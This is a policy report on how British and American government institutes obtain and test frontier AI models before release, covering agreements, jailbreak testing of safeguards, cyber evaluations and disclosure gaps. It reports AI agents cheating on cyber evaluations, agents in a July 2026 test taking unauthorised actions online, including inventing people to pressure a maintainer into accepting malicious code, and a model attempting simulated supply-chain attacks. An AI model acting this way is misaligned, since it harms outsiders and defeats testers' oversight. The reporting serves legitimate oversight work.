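Testers can't save much time by skipping the checks. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore has to look at how a model reached an answer before counting the answer as a success.

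If the testers report a serious weakness on the second Wednesday, the developer has two days left. It may be able to correct a software fault overnight, but a filter that misses a whole category of dangerous requests may need retraining. The developer can delay the launch, limit what the model may do, or launch anyway. Retesting is probably the first step to be dropped, which would leave the institute with only the developer's assurance that the fix works.

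Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change considerably during a longer test of 20 working days, so testers who start early may spend their time on the wrong version, while those who wait for the final version may have no time to test it. An institute could start early and rerun its most worrying tests on the last checkpoint, if the developer supplies it.

The institute can publish its results soon after the launch, without the details that would help attackers. UK AISI published its cyber results on Claude Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic announcing the model in April 2026 (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*). Such results don't certify that a model is safe, and UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for that.

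### The joint work of 2025

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic eased the time pressure by letting British and American testers work on their safeguards for months, before and after launches. Both companies published accounts of this work on 12 September.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), UK AISI began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May. OpenAI supplied helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and its internal policy on biological misuse. It let the testers read the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. It switched off some safeguards, including account bans, so that the testers could examine one layer at a time and keep testing after a monitor caught them. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer a range of forbidden requests.

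The two teams met about once a week through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing its policy enforcement, and to others by retraining its filters, but it doesn't say how long the fixes took. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they succeeded.

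CAISI worked on the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer and websites on a customer's behalf. CAISI staff had early access and later tested the released version. They found two new weaknesses that could, in certain circumstances, have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. CAISI first thought nobody could exploit them, then built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both weaknesses within one business day.

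Anthropic gave the two institutes similar access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, early versions of the company's filters, documents on their design and known weaknesses, and the scores the filters produced. The teams were in daily contact during critical phases. Anthropic gives five examples of what the testers found or built, but doesn't give a total or say how long repairs took. It patched some weaknesses directly, and one discovery led it to restructure its safeguards, which would be very hard to do in the last two days before a launch.

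The companies supplied all these figures and had reason to present the work as a success. Short statements from UK AISI (*How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*) and NIST endorse the companies' accounts but don't add a count. It would be useful to know which weaknesses were still open when each product launched. OpenAI concedes that some of these failures would have been much harder for real attackers to reach without the testers' special access. That is a good argument for giving testers such access, but also a reason not to count each of the more than a dozen reports as a way in for criminals.

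### Ten runs of a simulated attack

Even with a suitable model and enough time, testers have to decide how much they can conclude from a few results. UK AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a model has to complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

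It is tempting to conclude that the first checkpoint succeeds 30% of the time and that the newer one is twice as good. Ten attempts can't support either claim. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well, and for small samples statisticians often use Wilson's formula. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, the ends of the interval are

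(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. With *p* = 0.6 it comes to (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or about 31% to 83%.

A true success rate of 45% would fit both results. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but comparing the checkpoints directly gives only weak evidence of one. If the two were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur about 37% of the time. With 100 attempts each and the same success rates, the intervals would be 22–40% and 50–69%, which would be strong evidence of improvement. But UK AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, so ninety more attempts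 per checkpoint would take money and time that testers may not have before a launch.

The improvement is probably real, because the newer checkpoint also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier checkpoint had never finished it. The change in GPT-5.5's score on The Last Ones, by contrast, shows little. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the score from UK AISI's first report on that model as 2 of 10, and the May figure was 3 of 10.

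As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, a success proves that a model can do at least that much, so a single finished attack would have proved that Mythos Preview could take over this network. The exact rate matters more for estimating how many tries an attacker would need. At 11%, an attacker who made five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 44% of the time, and at 60%, about 99% of the time. Failures prove much less, because by the same formula a model that failed all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 28%.

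All these rates are for a small, weakly defended network that the attacker has already entered. UK AISI also found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the token limit, and expected it to do better with a higher limit.

Testing an early checkpoint can also understate what the final model can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation, distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger April version, which Anthropic gave to the participants in Project Glasswing. On that account, UK AISI's first published result seems to have described a weaker model than the one those companies received, so anyone who relied on the April post alone would have underestimated the stronger version. A right to test the final checkpoint would deal with this, but none of the public memoranda includes one.

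### When a test reaches real people

Testers who get the most capable models with the fewest safeguards also have to contain those models. In July 2026, agents that UK AISI was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet over about three days.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. Staff had switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, in 1 of its 35 runs.

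In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent, and 10 in 122 is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere.

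The agents reached the internet through access UK AISI had given them, not by breaking out of the test environment. The institute had not told them what to avoid doing online. In some runs, staff had also set up the task incorrectly, so it appeared impossible to complete within the rules. However, agents also exceeded the limits in some runs that were set up correctly. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models, and admits it did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

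On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that UK AISI cut off all users' access to the models later that day and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute found that no harm had resulted, but in several cases only because a person was vigilant.

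A tester needs money and skilled staff to contain such agents. UK AISI is adding tighter control of network connections, monitoring that can block an agent while it works, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Developers have also raised their own standards. In August 2026 OpenAI announced isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger weight security for its more capable models, and paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not yet comply. A new institute that asks for a reduced-safeguard model will presumably have to show it can meet similar standards.

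### GPT-6 Astra with its filters off

In September UK AISI published a test of similar behaviour in a full simulation, where an agent could not reach real people. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, describes the targets as simulated open-source maintainers. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other programs depend on. The testers had not asked for such attacks, but UK AISI reported that Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, engaged in them more often than earlier OpenAI models.

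With the filters on, the testers might have seen only a series of blocked requests. They would then have struggled to tell whether the model was keeping to its task or a filter was stopping it. The difference matters because filters can fail and a developer may relax them for approved customers. The test doesn't show how often the product on sale would attempt such an attack, and testers would have to repeat the test with the filters on to find out.

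In the British test, Astra attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models did, which officials would not have expected from OpenAI's own results. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning that it more reliably behaves as its developer intends, and as better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of the company's internal coding tasks, Socket counts 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol, out of 54,218 tasks. Both sets of results can be right, because the tests used different settings. Fewer than two tasks in a thousand drew a serious flag for either model in OpenAI's simulation, while UK AISI used a setting in which an attack on outsiders was a realistic temptation.

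## The United Kingdom: which models it tested and which it did not

The British government does not publish a full list of the models that UK AISI has tested. Most of what outsiders know comes from the developers. They usually release a new model with a system card, which describes what the model can do, which dangers the company looked for and who helped. Ministers and the institute have confirmed some other tests.

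The earliest clear case of UK AISI testing a model before release is Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2024, it announced that UK AISI had already tested it and shared the results with the American institute. The two institutes then tested an upgraded version together before Anthropic released it that October, and published a joint report four weeks after the launch.

OpenAI followed in September 2024, writing in *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (2024) that it had recently formalised agreements with both institutes and given them early access to a research version of the model. OpenAI and UK AISI therefore had an agreement of some kind about ten months before DSIT signed its memorandum with the company. The text does not appear to be public, but the agreement would explain why South Korea's ministry counted the British institute among those with an OpenAI agreement.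 In December 2024 the two institutes published a joint pre-release test of the finished o1.

The work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025 began before their launches and continued afterward. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 says that both institutes had early access to the model and tested its safeguards and its cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. Google's November 2025 launch announcement for Gemini 3 named UK AISI among the outside bodies with early access.

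Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but, unusually, did not offer it to the public. The company gave it to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that UK AISI had tested it too. The institute published its findings within six days of the announcement. Even its lightest tier of tests normally takes longer than that, including checks and reporting, so it had probably started before the announcement. By 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) were warning business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models were becoming able to do hacking work that used to require rare expertise.

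In June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

UK AISI also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The results came out on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began rolling out the model. In October, Narayan confirmed that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express. Google had announced Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Narayan's statement doesn't show whether the testing began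 before that date.

| Model | Date | Before or after release | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Before | Anthropic |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | Before | Anthropic and both institutes |
| o1-preview and o1 | September to December 2024 | Before | OpenAI and both institutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | After 25 March 2025 | After | Google |
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | Before and after | OpenAI |
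| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Before and after | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Before, for less than a week | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | Before | Google |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Before | Ministers and UK AISI |
| Claude Fable | By June 2026 | Before | A minister in the Lords |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Before | UK AISI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | During restricted access, perhaps earlier | Narayan |

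The table is certainly incomplete. The Decoder put the total in April 2026 at at least 16 models, including three frontier models tested before launch. The figure of three looks too low, because developers had by then announced early British access to at least six models. It may be an old count that journalists have kept repeating.

Every model in the table comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Other developers may have given access without announcing it, so their absence doesn't prove that they refused. The depth of testing also varied widely, which the table doesn't show. Around the launch of GPT-5, UK AISI spent months on OpenAI's prototype safeguards, but it had Sonnet 4.5 for only a few days.

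### Why developers take part

No British law made any of these companies cooperate, so they presumably expected to gain something, most simply skilled work at the taxpayer's expense. A developer can hire biologists and hackers, but it can't easily hire people who know what a state's intelligence services know about weapons programmes. UK AISI has links to the intelligence services. Adam Beaumont, who served as its interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to the institute's website.

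The work also finds faults that a company would rather hear about privately. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite DSIT's annual report for the claim that UK AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. The figure doesn't distinguish a trivial jailbreak from a route to a biological weapon. Still, OpenAI changed its product and retrained some filters in response to UK AISI's reports in 2025, so it took at least some findings seriously. When the institute published its first large report on trends in AI, Narayan described the aim as finding vulnerabilities and fixing them "before they are widely used", according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

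A government test can also make a company's claims more believable. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had built a model, Mythos Preview, that was too good at hacking to release openly. Coming from the company alone, that could sound like marketing. UK AISI then supported Anthropic's account by reporting that the model was a significant step beyond earlier ones. It added that it couldn't tell whether the model could break into well-defended systems, a caveat that probably made its support more convincing.

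Developers may also hope that voluntary testing will help them avoid stricter rules. Narayan came close to describing it as a substitute for such rules in February 2026, in evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, published as *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, compared AI with medicines and put it to him that Britain has no real system of prior approval for AI. He answered that regulators mostly check compliance after release, and that the government had set up UK AISI to assess models and help developers reduce risks before release. He called this combination of checks "an appropriate starting position".

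If developers stopped cooperating, ministers could no longer give that answer and would find it harder to resist a licensing law. A company that dislikes licensing therefore has a reason to keep sending models. This motive is an inference, since companies are unlikely to state it in public.

The same dislike of rules can make a company withhold access. Insiders at several developers told Politico in April 2024 that they feared setting a precedent, because other countries might demand whatever Britain got. By late 2026, some developers were asking for rules. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called on 30 November for the US government to have the power to temporarily halt the development of advanced systems. But a company can want a strong law at home and still fear having to deal with many testing regimes abroad, so the worry about precedent has probably not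 disappeared.

Personal ties seem to have helped at the start. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. Those three companies supplied every model in the table, but they also build most of the models that a tester would want first, so the meeting doesn't fully explain the institute's access.

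### Money and staff

UK AISI can offer developers useful work partly because it can afford to hire technical staff. The Decoder reports that it has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff. An Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, puts the American institute's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget. That implies about $80 million a year for UK AISI, so the £100 million presumably covers more than one year.

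The institute pays above the usual civil service rates but, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, less than the private sector. It has still recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Former employees of a developer know which versions of a model exist, what to ask for, and which requests would take the company's engineers a month. They may also find it easier to win their former colleagues' trust, though critics could fairly see this as a drawback in a tester.

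The European Union's AI Office has more than 125 staff and is backed by a binding law, yet in April 2026 the European Commission did not say whether the office had access to Mythos. Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, was talking to Anthropic and had learned something about how the model worked, but had not been able to test it directly. The Decoder attributes the difference between the EU and the UK largely to technical capacity. As recently as autumn 2025, the AI Office was struggling to recruit because pay was rigid and hiring was so slow that candidates took other jobs.

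Capacity is only part of the explanation. The American institute, which has much less money but belongs to the developers' home government, also receives models before release. UK AISI had lost none of its expertise by September 2026, when it disclosed that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. Technical capacity makes a developer more willing to grant access, but it gives the institute no recourse if the developer refuses.

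### Late and missing access

The first complaints came from the companies. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that they were pressing the new institute to explain which tests it would run, how long the tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. The Bletchley statement had covered none of these questions, which were reasonable to ask before handing over an unreleased product.

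Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (2024) reported that, by late April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had yet to give UK AISI access to their models before release. Google DeepMind had come close, allowing tests on its most capable Gemini models before their full release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement, and that the company was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to the principle, arguing that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction. He said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

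Later events supported Anthropic's explanation, as the company gave UK AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet within about two months. OpenAI had an agreement with the institute by September. For these two companies, the evidence fits a slow start better than a refusal, although the bad publicity may have made them act sooner.

A dispute over Google the following year concerned what counts as a release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and called it experimental. It published a first, short safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, which accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Time magazine's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind said it was fulfilling its public commitments and that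 its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent rigorous checks, including by UK AISI. But the company also told the magazine that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the March release.

The Seoul commitments do not promise any government early access, so Google broke no specific term by sharing the model late. The complaint about slow publication was stronger, because the signatories had promised to be open about their safety work. Google had also joined a discussion at Bletchley whose agreed conclusion was that governments should help test models both before and after deployment. If a company can release a model to the public and call it an experiment, it can choose almost any date as the date of deployment. The parliamentarians asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it. The British memoranda contain no agreed definition of "deployment" either.

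Google gave UK AISI early access to Gemini 3 that November, and in December it signed the memorandum promising "priority technical access". The letter may have contributed to both steps, but Google had worked with the institute since 2023 and may have planned them anyway.

The public record is thinnest for Meta and xAI. Both took part in the Bletchley session on testing, but the government declined to answer a January 2026 parliamentary question about whether UK AISI had received their latest models before release. While Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models, British testers could download them after launch without permission. Early access was therefore less important than for a closed model, although a warning after launch would have come too late to keep a dangerous model off the internet. xAI seems not to have given a public explanation comparable to Clegg's. The nearest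 thing to a confirmation is ITPro's report that xAI would give its models to both the British and American institutes, but ITPro may have conflated the two arrangements.

UK AISI's May 2026 research partnership with Microsoft leaves a similar gap, because neither side has announced that the institute will get early access to Microsoft's own models.

In September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had twice declined within a month to submit a model to UK AISI. These cases differ from the earlier ones because, according to newspapers, the White House had asked both companies to hold models back.

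### Models at work before any test

A developer could finish training a model in January, let its own engineers use it from that week on, and give UK AISI a checkpoint in April, ahead of a launch in May. The institute would have had access before deployment in the usual sense, but by then the model could have spent three months writing code for the company, including software for training its successor and monitoring other models. Testing might then show that the model sometimes hides its mistakes or plants flaws in software. The developer could postpone the launch, but it would also have to work out which of its own systems the model had worked on.

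The institute's directors raised this problem in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the government published on 30 November. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, they wrote that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them to the public, and that some may never be released. Governments and independent researchers therefore risk learning what AI can do only after a long delay.

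ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German commentary on the letter, lists several of its figures on how much work such models already do. The average OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for each day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. About 30,000 agents run at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. At that volume, people can't read everything the agents produce, so companies will have to use other AI systems to check it, and errors those systems miss could carry over into the next generation of models.

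Most of these numbers come from the developers' own measurements, and the directors stress how uncertain they are about the pace. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress. They are more certain about the state of safety research. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's judgement that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be enough for much more capable systems.

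The British system has the most difficulty with models that are never released, because developers and the institute plan their tests around a release. A company that keeps a model in-house never reaches the point at which it would normally invite the testers, yet it might be keeping the model back because it is dangerous. In late November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They believed that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening fast. Unnamed employees may exaggerate, but they may also be the only people outside management who have used the unreleased models.

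Developers do share some information about internal use. The letter draws on data from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 10 Downing Street says that Burnham pressed Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on what they were seeing in their own research. This information gives the government a rough idea of the pace, but it doesn't allow UK AISI to run its own tests.

As a remedy, the institute plans to publish draft industry standards on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. Downing Street promised details before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The standards could specify when a company should tell a government about a powerful internal model, but following them would be voluntary.

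Amodei's proposal of 30 November would go further in one respect. The Business Times reports that he asked Congress to bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using their latest models to train future ones. Outside testers could use that time, which is roughly two to three times as long as the 20 working days in the EU's code of practice. As reported, the ban would cover only the training of successors, so engineers could presumably still use the new model for other work from the first day. The proposal also does not guarantee British testers a copy of the model.

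### What ministers will not confirm

The parliamentary question of January 2026 was whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given early access to their most recent models, as Google had for Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", or on which models it has access to. He cited commercial and security sensitivities and added that UK AISI aims to publish results where it can, as reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

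Those reasons are good before a launch, because confirming that the institute had a new model could alert competitors and show hackers where to find a version with weak safeguards. But the question was about models that companies had already released, and for those the reasons are much weaker. Confirming that testers had a model for two weeks last autumn would be of almost no use to an attacker.

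The government has also made exceptions. Three months after his refusal, Narayan confirmed the test of Mythos Preview. In June a minister mentioned Fable to the Lords, and in October Narayan named Gemini 4 Argon. All three statements were good news for the institute. The pattern is not necessarily cynical, since Anthropic and Google may have agreed to those disclosures and other companies may not have. But when a government announces only the access it gets, outsiders can't tell whether a company refused access to an unmentioned model or the institute tested it without saying so.

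UK AISI may need to be discreet to keep its access to models. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. If UK AISI named every company that turned it down, some might stop talking to it. A list of models and testing dates, published some months after each launch, would embarrass fewer people and still let Parliament see which developers never appear. The parliamentarians who wrote to Google in 2025 wanted the company to publish much the same information, including the names of the government testers and the dates of their work.

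On 7 September 2026, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for confirmation. Summer holidays and the break-up of DSIT that July may explain the delay.

UK AISI did disclose one refusal that month, in its published letter about Mythos 5.1. Ministers have never confirmed that it lost access more widely. When reporters asked Narayan about this in October, he said he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models. He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

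## The United States: agreements with five developers

By May 2026, the American institute had agreements with five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. All five agreements provide for testing before release. The developers are based in the United States or have American parent companies, whereas the British institute has to persuade foreign companies to share their models.

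### The first two agreements

The institute announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. NIST described each one as a framework for giving the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies also planned to research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

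That is more than the other countries' public documents promise, but NIST only summarised the memoranda, and neither it nor the companies appear to have published the texts. The word "major" could matter a good deal, because a company might make a model much better at hacking and sell it as a small update to an existing product, and outsiders can't tell whether the memorandum would cover that update.

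The Department of Energy (2024) published the full text of a memorandum on AI testing that it made that summer with the Commerce Department, the institute's parent department. An agreement with a company may contain commercial secrets, but officials could redact those before publishing it.

Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the two memoranda as not legally binding. They came in the same week that California's legislature passed SB-1047, a safety bill with penalties for developers that violated it. OpenAI had written to lawmakers with concerns about the bill, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the federal agreement by posting that it was "important that this happens at the national level", which Jackson took as a dig at California. A company that wanted to avoid state penalties had a reason to show that voluntary federal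 testing could work.

### Renegotiation and three more developers

The memoranda survived the change from President Biden to President Trump, but their terms changed. On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the renamed institute, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, took the earlier partnerships to be those with OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither NIST nor MeriTalk says which clauses changed.

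NIST's 2024 announcement emphasized safety across a range of risk areas and ways to reduce those risks. Its 2026 announcement emphasized national security, "voluntary product improvements" and the government's understanding of international competition in AI. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* gives offensive hacking and help with developing weapons as examples of what CAISI tests for. The change in emphasis may be mostly political presentation, since the British and American institutes had already tested for such dangers under Biden.

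The commerce secretary also made CAISI the industry's main federal contact for testing commercial AI. This could benefit companies, because the defence, energy and intelligence agencies might otherwise each have asked for a copy of the same model.

The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that five developers had agreements after the May announcement. Meta was not among them.

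### What CAISI has disclosed about its tests

Developers often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. This combination is useful for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A tester may need to compare the model's answers with secret government information, and questions sent over an ordinary connection to the developer's servers could reveal what the government knows. Staff with security clearances can ask these questions more safely on a classified system.

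NIST doesn't explain how a model gets onto a classified system. The developer might install the weights on government computers, which would create a serious risk of theft, or the two sides might arrange a secure connection. Classified testing makes it harder to fix the problems that testers find. If the developer's engineers have no clearance, CAISI may be able to tell them that the model gave dangerous help but not which part of the answer was correct.

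CAISI also runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. Evaluators from across the government can take part in tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. This gives a small institute access to weapons experts it could not afford to hire. A developer might worry about which agencies see the results, because some buy its products and others may investigate it. The agreements may restrict how agencies use the findings, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

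By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month if the count starts with the memoranda of August 2024. The total includes tests before and after release. NIST doesn't say how many models CAISI tested, and the number could be much smaller than 40 if it tested some of them several times.

Some of the models CAISI had seen were still unreleased when NIST published the figure. NIST doesn't name them, so they may have been only weeks from launch. The figure also doesn't show whether CAISI gets models that a company plans to keep for its own engineers, a gap that worried the directors of the British institute.

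The other working terms are unpublished, including how long CAISI has with each model, whether a developer can decline to supply one, who controls publication of the results, and how either side can end the agreement. NIST's phrase "voluntary product improvements" suggests that if CAISI finds a serious danger shortly before a launch, it can recommend a fix, but the company decides whether to make it.

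### Money, leadership and silence

CAISI has better access to models than most institutes but much less money than the British one. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, describes a year of leadership turnover. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, led CAISI when it announced the May agreements, then resigned in July.

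According to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026), a Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but still had not done so in November.

CAISI has also stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August. The tests may well have continued, but without reports outsiders can't see what CAISI finds or whether developers act on it. The joint work of 2025 is still the best public evidence that its testing leads to fixes.

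Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions, and the AP gave no example of an altered finding. Even so, the arrangement would give developers an obvious place to complain about test results they disliked.

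### Other agencies and auditors move in

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave other agencies the leading role in one kind of testing. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to develop a classified method for measuring how well AI models perform cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies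 that would use it to protect critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a three-day access period would also be allowed. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR Group, reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. The firm also found that only the signed version lists the Commerce Department among the bodies to consult.

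The June order does not mention CAISI, which had been the industry's main point of contact in May. The agencies in charge must consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, when they design the system. But the order does not list Commerce among the bodies for the NSA to consult on the most important decision, whether a particular model is covered.

It is unclear how the new tests fit with CAISI's agreements, because the White House did not publish the framework. It announced on 3 August that the document was finished. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the text, the testing metrics or a start date. It also would not say who had seen the document, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September,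 according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

#### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

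Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for signs that they are breaking into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix the problems.

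Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies can choose their own auditors and will develop standards together. The accord doesn't provide for a government auditor or a common test method.

CAISI could have been the accord's outside evaluator, since it already tests models from most of the signatories, but the accord allows private firms to do this instead. These firms may be good at checking whether a company follows its own procedures, but most will not have classified information about weapons. Meta and Nvidia also signed the accord without having announced agreements with CAISI, while Microsoft has an agreement but did not sign.

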